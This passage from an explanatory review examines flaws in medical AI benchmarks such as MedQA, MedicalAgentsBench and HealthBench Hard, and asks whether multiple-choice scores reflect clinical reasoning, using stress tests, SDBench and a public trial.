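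|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong according to the key | 255 | 160 (63%) | 95 (37%) |
| Right according to the key | 64 | 62 (97%) | 2 (3%) |

Some of the large gap between 37% and 3% must come from faulty or disputed keys among the questions that GPT-4 missed. But GPT-4's fluent explanations also influenced the clinicians, leading them to the key when GPT-4 was right and away from it when GPT-4 was wrong.

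A change partway through the study suggests how strong this influence was. For the first 149 questions, the clinicians did not know that the questions were especially difficult for the model. Before the last 170, Recchia and colleagues told them that GPT-4 got only 20% of them right. The first clinician's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The warning was enough to bring this clinician's answers 12 points closer to the key, and faulty questions can't explain those points. The second clinicians' results hardly changed (53.7% before the warning and 54.1% after).

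Differences between British and American practice are another possible cause. MedQA's answer keys assume US practice, and British recommendations often differ. Cervical screening, for example, has traditionally started at 21 in the United States and starts at about 25 in England, so a British doctor could give the right answer for a patient in England and be marked wrong. Country of training doesn't seem to explain much, though. The surgical resident, who had passed all the US licensing exams, matched the key on 57.1% of 35 questions, the same rate as the doctor who was about to register in the UK. With so few questions, each rate could be off by 16 points, so a moderate effect would not show up.

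The low agreement rates don't mean that almost half of the answer keys are wrong. The US physicians who reviewed MedQA for Saab and colleagues unanimously faulted only 7.4% of its questions, although they reviewed easy questions as well as hard ones. Doctors can also answer a sound question incorrectly when it is outside their specialty, and most of the doctors in *FindTheFlaws* were general practitioners.

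Results from a stronger model support the view that many of the questions GPT-4 missed are sound. Recchia and colleagues asked several models whether GPT-4's solution to each of the 222 reliable questions was correct. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 84% of the solutions correctly, compared with 58% for a single clinician. Some of the answers may have been in o3-mini's training data, since MedQA has been public for years. Still, if a clinician's answer matches the key and o3-mini recognizes that GPT-4's answer is wrong, the question is most likely sound but was too difficult for GPT-4.

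### How much of a hard subset is sound and difficult

Only medical students have checked the MedicalAgentsBench questions themselves. They removed a question if at least two of them agreed on the problem, and they removed 21 in total: five for wrong answers, five for missing context and eleven as clinically irrelevant. That is about 2% of the candidates, but the true share of flawed questions is almost certainly higher, since one of the examples that Shao and colleagues print still has an answer key that contradicts dental textbooks.

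The audit allows a rougher but probably more realistic estimate. Suppose that the 38% of hard questions that defeat nearly all of Molavi and colleagues' configurations are like the questions that all twelve models missed, and that the other 62% are like those on which the leading models disagree. Then the share of the subset with a doubtful key is

0.38 × 0.61 + 0.62 × 0.13 ≈ 0.31.

The same calculation gives about 8% if it counts only wrong and outdated keys. Another 12% of the hard questions are no longer difficult, since most configurations now solve them. That leaves 57% to 80% that are both sound and difficult, depending on whether a question with two defensible answers counts as sound. In *FindTheFlaws*, at least one clinician supported the key for 63% of the MedQA questions that GPT-4 missed, which is within this range.

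This range could easily be wrong. A question that all twelve models miss is a more extreme case than one that two of fourteen configurations solve, so the 61% rate is probably too high for the hardest questions. The estimate also depends on a model's assessment of the answer keys. Most importantly, more than half of the hard subset comes from MedXpertQA, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and MedExQA, which the audit did not cover. The range is even less reliable for individual benchmarks. The hard PubMedQA questions, on which models score far below chance, probably contain many more disputed keys than the hard MedQA questions.

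No team of doctors has published the share of wrong answer keys in the hard part of MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MMLU-Pro or MedXpertQA. Nor has anyone measured how many of the sound questions depend on a rare fact and how many on a chain of reasoning. Matching Shao and colleagues' step counts with models' errors would be a start.

Such a count is feasible. At 29 minutes per question, one clinician would need a little over 400 hours to review all 862 questions, and two independent reviewers would need about 830 in total. The reviewers should come from the relevant specialties, answer before they see the key, and not see any model's answer until they have finished.

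## What the scores say about clinical reasoning

Even a hard subset with no faulty questions is a set of exam questions, and only part of a doctor's work resembles an exam. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to conclude that a model with 95% on MedQA reasons like a doctor, or that a model with 30% on a hard subset cannot reason clinically. People draw both conclusions, but each depends on assumptions that usually go unstated. Researchers have tested several of these assumptions.

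### What clinicians mean by clinical reasoning

A doctor usually starts with little information, such as a patient's age and main complaint. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next. The doctor forms a few hypotheses, asks questions and orders tests that would tell them apart, revises the hypotheses after each result, and repeats this until the evidence is good enough to commit to a diagnosis. This takes judgment about which question would be most informative, whether a test is worth its cost and the burden on the patient, and when to stop. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* extends the process to the treatment decision.

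Most of the clinical reasoning is done before a MedQA question begins. One question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urinating. In a clinic he might mention only the pain, and the doctor would have to think of asking about his sex life and ordering a urine culture. The question writer has already done both, and has left out the many facts about him that don't matter.

| Part of clinical reasoning | In a clinic | In a multiple-choice question |
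|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The doctor decides what to ask, examine and test | The writer has already chosen the findings |
| Weighing uncertainty | Many conditions are possible, and some findings mislead | The candidate compares a few named possibilities, one of which is correct |
| Revising a diagnosis | Results arrive over hours or days | All the findings arrive at once |
| Choosing an action | The doctor can treat, test, refer or wait | Some questions ask for the next step, from a list |

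A vignette can test whether someone interprets findings correctly and, in part, whether they choose a sensible next step. A one-line MedMCQA question tests less of this, and PubMedQA contains no patient cases.

### Does 95% on MedQA mean that a model reasons like a doctor?

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model chose the recorded answer to 95% of the questions.
2. It found those answers by working through the cases.
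3. Whoever can work through such cases can also do the other things that a doctor does when reasoning about a patient.

The leading models of 2026 score about 95%. To test whether they work through the cases, researchers have changed the format of the questions without changing the medical content.

### The same questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal retested their twelve main models on the same 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets without the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and all twelve models did significantly worse. The table shows five of them. The scores without options were calculated from the published running costs and costs per correct answer, and are accurate to about a percentage point.

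| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 66% | 24 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 61% | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60% | 29 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 49% | 38 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 39% | 40 |

Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus are tied when the questions include answer options, but Luna leads by about five points without them. The harder format therefore shows a difference between the models that the ordinary one does not.

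Lucky guesses account for only about six points of the drop, since correcting for guessing lowers the score from 82.3% to 76.4%. That leaves about 25 points to explain.

Grading errors are not the main cause of the 31-point drop, though free-text answers are harder to grade because a correct one can be worded in many ways. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the key under one fixed set of instructions. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one, but those are the easy cases. A licensed veterinarian also reviewed 50 randomly chosen verdicts, agreeing with 49, including all 25 rejections, and disagreeing with none. A sample of 25 can't rule out an error rate of about 11% among rejections, which would put the true mean five or six points higher. A physician would have been a better reviewer.

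Questions that make no sense without their options are a bigger worry. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar, and another reads only "HIV can -". No dentist or doctor could produce the keyed answer to either without seeing the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran every question and did not count how many are like this, so nobody knows how much of the 25 points these questions account for.

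The options help models by letting them rule out some answers and recognize others. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a score with the options visible does not measure what a model could produce without them, which seems right. It is less clear that this distinguishes models from doctors, because people also recognize answers they couldn't have recalled, and no doctor took this test with or without the options.

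Nananukul and Kejriwal also suggest that medically trained models rely on the answer options more than general ones do, because the two MedGemma models lost the most. But on MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, close to the average, while Qwen 3.5 9B lost 35.3. Two models are too few to settle the question.

### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which removed the familiar answer but kept the multiple-choice format. A clinician checked that the new option was correct, and 68 questions passed. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

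All six models did worse. Of the two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The other four lost between 18 and 26 answers each, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29.

MedQA questions usually ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so a candidate can answer by ranking the options. When "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option, the candidate must instead judge whether every remaining option is bad enough to reject, which is harder. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that a model that really reasoned would not be affected, because the reasoning about the patient stays the same. In the clinician's check, the replacement failed for 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because another option became defensible once the best one was removed. Human candidates would probably lose marks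 too, but the study did not test any.

Still, the size of the drop matters, because a model that can reason that a patient needs only reassurance should also detect when reassurance is missing from the list. Four of the six models often chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis instead. Scores fell much less for the two models with trained reasoning, so at least some of their MedQA score comes from working through the case. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points has an interval from about 3 to 19.

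### Questions without their pictures

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, reports a wider set of stress tests on six models. Its questions combine a short case with a medical image, so the results apply to MedQA only indirectly. They still show how well a strong model can score using cues unrelated to the patient.

The clearest test used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%. With the images removed, GPT-5 scored 37.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it mostly declined to answer. A careful doctor would also decline, but the scoring gives no credit for doing so.

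Gu and colleagues then replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, and GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, exactly chance. So the cue must lie in how the options relate to one another or to the wording of the question. GPT-5 may have memorized the set, or it may have learned to pick the option that examiners tend to build the others around. With the images present, the same change raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

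In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. On 40 such questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as reliance on learned pairings of image and answer, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 still followed the new image in about half the cases.

Shuffling the options had a much smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points (about ten questions) without images and gained 4.6 points with them. Differences of that size could easily be noise on 175 questions.

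These experiments weaken but do not refute the claim that a model finds its MedQA answers by working through the cases. Part of the score comes from the answer options. The size of that part is uncertain for the best models of 2026, because only the test without options included any of them.

### From exam cases to clinical work

Suppose that a model does work through the cases. It remains to be seen whether this ability carries over to patients. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, looked for an answer in published studies. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models on clinical tasks, from 168 studies, and asked whether the models that rank high on benchmarks also rank high on those tasks. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation:

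ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. If two neighboring models swap places and the rest keep theirs, ρ is 0.5 with three models and 0.8 with four.

Of the 15 benchmarks compared, MedQA had the highest correlation with performance on clinical tasks, at 0.59. MedMCQA had 0.54, MMLU-Pro 0.40 and PubMedQA 0.39. The clinical tasks in the collection involved only 3.6 models on average, so a correlation of 0.59 means, roughly, that ranking models by MedQA score gives the same order as a clinical task, apart from a swap or so.

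MedQA's correlation with clinical evaluations is useful, but it is weaker evidence about clinical reasoning than it looks. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, had 0.52. Most of MedQA's correlation may come from better models being better at nearly everything. In addition, 66% of the "clinical" evaluations were multiple-choice, and many used board exams or quizzes. MedQA predicted results on such exams well, but it was much worse at predicting results on patient communication, overall management and extracting information from records. Kim and Yoon also estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them.

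A rank correlation also doesn't measure absolute performance. Models could rank in the same order on MedQA and in the clinic even if all of them were unsafe in the clinic.

*AgentClinic* turns MedQA cases into conversations in which one model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The doctor has 20 exchanges to ask questions and request measurements before making a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 62.1% of diagnoses correct. GPT-4 got 51.6% and GPT-4o got 34.2%, although both score above 86% on MedQA's ordinary questions. Three physicians under the same rules averaged 54%, with a very wide margin of error. The conversations were hard for doctors too, so the drop from the exam score is not unique to models. But GPT-4o does slightly better than GPT-4 on MedQA and far worse here, a reversal that exam scores can't predict. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer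 ones would probably do much better.

### When members of the public ask for advice

Real people often don't give the clear answers that simulated patients do. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial, first posted in 2025, with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to decide what might be causing it and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

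When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, while participants who used them were right in less than 44.2%, again no better than the control group.

The trial shows that a model's knowledge can fail to reach the person who needs it. Participants left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. A good doctor would have asked for the missing details, but a MedQA question never requires this because the vignette is complete. The trial has limits. Its participants were acting out a written scenario, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully or less. The models are also old.

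### Does 30% on a hard subset mean that a model cannot reason clinically?

The opposite argument has the same shape:

1. The model chose the recorded answer to only 30% of the questions.
2. It missed the others because it could not reason through them.
3. Whoever cannot reason through these questions cannot reason about patients.

Models do score low on hard subsets, but partly because of how the questions were filtered. A model may also miss a question because it depends on a rare fact or has a doubtful answer key, so poor reasoning explains only some of the misses.

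Scores on these questions are even weaker evidence of how a model would perform with patients. GPT-4o averaged 26% on MedicalAgentsBench's hard questions, even when it reasoned step by step, but did more than twice as well as experienced physicians on a demanding test of diagnosis.

### Diagnosis one step at a time

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the SDBench test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, taken from a long-running series in which a hospital presents a puzzling patient to an expert. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis.

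A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers the requests. It reveals a finding only when asked for it and refuses vague requests. When someone ordered a test that the original article did not mention, early versions answered "Not Available", which revealed that the request did not lead toward the diagnosis. The Gatekeeper now invents a result consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

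A second model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 on criteria that physicians wrote. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient's care would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The benchmark also adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit. The table gives results from the 2025 preprint. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's own system, in which one model plays five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the others' work.

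| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the model itself, since o3 alone was almost as accurate as the panel. But o3 spent more than twice as much on tests as the physicians did. Nori and colleagues treat indiscriminate testing as a fault in clinical reasoning, one that an accuracy score would not show and that the panel largely corrected.

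The 21 generalists in the 2025 version could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The version published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 added a fairer comparison, with physicians who could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI system scored 83% on the journal cases and these physicians scored 36%. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report on the Korean news site iNews24, puts physicians without references at 22%. Reference materials therefore raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but the AI system still led by 47. On a second set of cases, from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

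### What the comparison controls for

Both sides began with the same few sentences, questioned the same Gatekeeper and had their diagnoses graded by the same rules. In-house physicians separately graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the grading model on very few, mostly because the model had been too strict. The cost estimate guards against a system that wins by ordering every test. The 2025 preprint also held back the 56 most recent cases until development ended, partly because many of them appeared after the models' training data ended. This limits contamination, though older cases in the full set may still have been in the training data.

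Other differences remain:

- **Who the doctors were.** The physicians were generalists. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. A generalist's usual response to such a patient is to call a colleague, and nobody was there to call.
- **The medium.** The physicians typed requests to a program. They could not see the patient, notice that he looked ill or follow up on a hesitation. This suits a language model better than a doctor.
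- **The cases.** Every journal case ends in a firm diagnosis, usually an unusual one. A doctor in ordinary practice must also recognize the many patients who have nothing serious, and a system that always looks for a rare disease would do well here and badly there. The emergency cases are a partial answer to this, and the system's lead was smaller on them.
- **What happens next.** The test ends with the diagnosis, so it does not cover the choice of treatment. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

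Despite these gaps, a low score on a hard subset does not rule out clinical reasoning. SDBench requires gathering information, weighing it, revising and knowing when to stop, the parts of clinical reasoning that multiple-choice questions leave out. Models did these well enough to beat physicians by a wide margin.

epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. The same model had scored 44.7% on MedXpertQA's filtered questions. However, M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study in which models settled on a diagnosis too early when several possibilities competed. The researchers concluded that such models were not ready to make decisions on their own. The two findings are compatible, because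 a model can reach the right answer more often than a doctor and still settle too early on a diagnosis in the cases it gets wrong.

The two kinds of test give such different results because different people and programs chose the cases. The journal's cases are hard for doctors, and physicians without references solved about one in five of them. Hard subsets contain questions that are hard for models. On Recchia and colleagues' set, made up mostly of MedQA questions that GPT-4 had missed, clinicians did much better than the models. Neither score is a neutral measure of who reasons better, because selecting cases that one side finds hard makes that side look weaker.

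### HealthBench Hard

Selection against models is not confined to multiple-choice questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, some with patients and some with professionals. Each ends with a message that the model must answer, and physicians have written criteria for a good answer to that conversation. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a negative one penalizes a harmful or missing element. The score for an answer is

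(points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available),

with anything below 0 counted as 0.

In an example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the blood pressure is still dropping after treatment. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The answer in the example mentions fluids and clotting factor but gives no dose and never says to call for help, so it scores 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which counts as 0.

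The conversations test skills that no multiple-choice question does. Some leave out a crucial detail, and a good answer asks for it. In others, a good answer says that nobody can tell yet. In one conversation, the user demands the definitive cause of a headache and refuses to give more information.

HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 of these conversations, which OpenAI selected because frontier models did badly on them. Warner and colleagues say those models scored under 32% on these conversations, and they found the subset about as hard for current models as MedXpertQA, which has a similar history.

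In a February 2026 update, Ravichandran and colleagues list scores of 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for GPT-5.1. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.19 and 0.02. Newer models have since replaced all five. The highest score on the list, 0.68, belongs to DR. INFO, a system that searches medical literature before it answers. Ravichandran and colleagues work for the company that sells DR. INFO, so that score needs independent confirmation.

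As with the other hard subsets, a low score is weak evidence of how a model handles the 4,000 conversations that OpenAI left out. The criteria also penalize different kinds of failings, such as giving dangerous advice, omitting a dose or not giving the right instruction until the fourth sentence. A score of 0.46 means that a model missed much of what physicians wanted to see, only some of which is reasoning.

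Oddly, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 score below the older GPT-5 in the list. OpenAI may have trained the later models to write differently, or the settings may have differed. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

### The case for multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests are still worth using, despite their flaws. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from MMLU-Pro's, checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They found a deep disconnect from clinical practice and widespread neglect of robustness and uncertainty. Those are good reasons to add other tests, but the alternatives also have drawbacks.

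Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran twelve models on all 3,076 questions for about $61, which is less than an hour of most physicians' time costs. A study like the one in *Science* needs doctors to work through cases by hand, so nobody will repeat it for every new model.

Multiple-choice scores are also easier to reproduce, because anyone can check them once a script has read the chosen letter. But the script can misread an answer. Warner and colleagues saw models marked wrong for a correct choice because of formatting, including GPT-5.1 when it wrote a paragraph instead of a letter. They fixed this with a script that also accepts the text of the option. Open-ended tests are harder to score reliably because the grader is itself a model. For HealthBench, Warner and colleagues replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, with the faster and cheaper GPT-5 mini, so their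 scores are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

The scores do carry information about clinical work. Despite the flaws in its data, MedQA had the highest correlation with clinical evaluations of any benchmark that Kim and Yoon examined. It is probably most informative about low-scoring models. A model that misses 40% of licensing questions lacks knowledge that a doctor needs, and conversational skill will not make up for it. The leading models are tied on MedQA, so their scores no longer help a buyer choose between them.

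An exam score is weaker evidence about a model than the same score is about a doctor. Defenders of the benchmarks can point out that doctors also sit multiple-choice exams and that the public accepts the results. But a medical student who passes has also spent years on hospital wards under supervision, and the exam is only one of several requirements. People who have exam knowledge tend to have bedside skill too, because the same training produces both. Models acquire their knowledge differently, and the results from *AgentClinic* and the Oxford trial suggest that they can have exam knowledge without matching bedside skill.

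Nananukul and Kejriwal would keep the existing benchmarks but make them more demanding. They suggest withholding the answer options, accepting more than one defensible answer, and revealing the findings of a case in stages. Withholding the options requires no new questions, only the removal of those that cannot be answered without them.
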